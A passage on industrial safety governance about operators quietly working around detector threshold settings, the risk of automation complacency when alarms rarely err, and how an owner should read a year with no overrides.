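A company can look for signs of this by comparing how long each shift leaves detectors out of service and checking whether readings have begun to cluster just below the threshold. If it punishes the first operator it catches, the others will probably hide their workarounds better. It is more useful to ask what was wrong with the setting, and to let operators object without giving their names to management. Someone must then be able to change the setting. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "transparency fallacy" for explanations that make an organisation look accountable when nobody can check or contest the decision.

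The opposite danger is that operators stop questioning the system. According to the NTSB, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Suppose a controller gives 200 warnings a year and one in a thousand is wrong. An operator who sees them all will see a wrong one about once every five years, too rarely to stay in the habit of checking. Ten simulated mistakes a year would provide much more practice. Operators should get this practice on a training simulator, so that nobody mistakes a real alarm for a drill.

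A year without any overrides may mean that the setting is right, that the operators have found a way round it, or that they are no longer checking. The owner should talk to each shift and look at a sample of the readings before concluding that the operators approve of the setting.
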